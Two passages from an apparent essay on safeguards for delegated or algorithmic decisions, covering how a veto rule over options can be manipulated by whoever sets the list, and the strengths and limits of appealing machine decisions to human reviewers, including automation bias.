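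This rule protects people from weights that nobody chose, but it gives power to whoever draws up the list of options. If an official added ten options that the minority liked even less, the minority could block only five of the twenty, and all five would be new ones. With just two options, the minority could block neither, so the rule would not have helped the student who needed to hear about the Pell Grant. People not yet born cannot consent, and if digital minds could vote, someone could win by making copies of them.

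**Appeal to a human reviewer** can correct errors in individual cases, especially when the machine lacked a relevant fact. It takes time and money, and it can bring back the biases that delegation was meant to remove, because a patient with a moving story may do better than one who is equally ill but less eloquent. The reviewer may also defer to the machine. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022) found in *Zombies in the Loop?* that people trusted an algorithm's ethical advice even after learning reasons to distrust it. A hospital could reduce this risk by asking reviewers to reach their own decision before they see the machine's. It could also look for patterns in successful appeals and correct the same errors for other patients. An appeal can only help while there is still time to change the decision, so it could correct a patient's place on a waiting list but could not undo human extinction.
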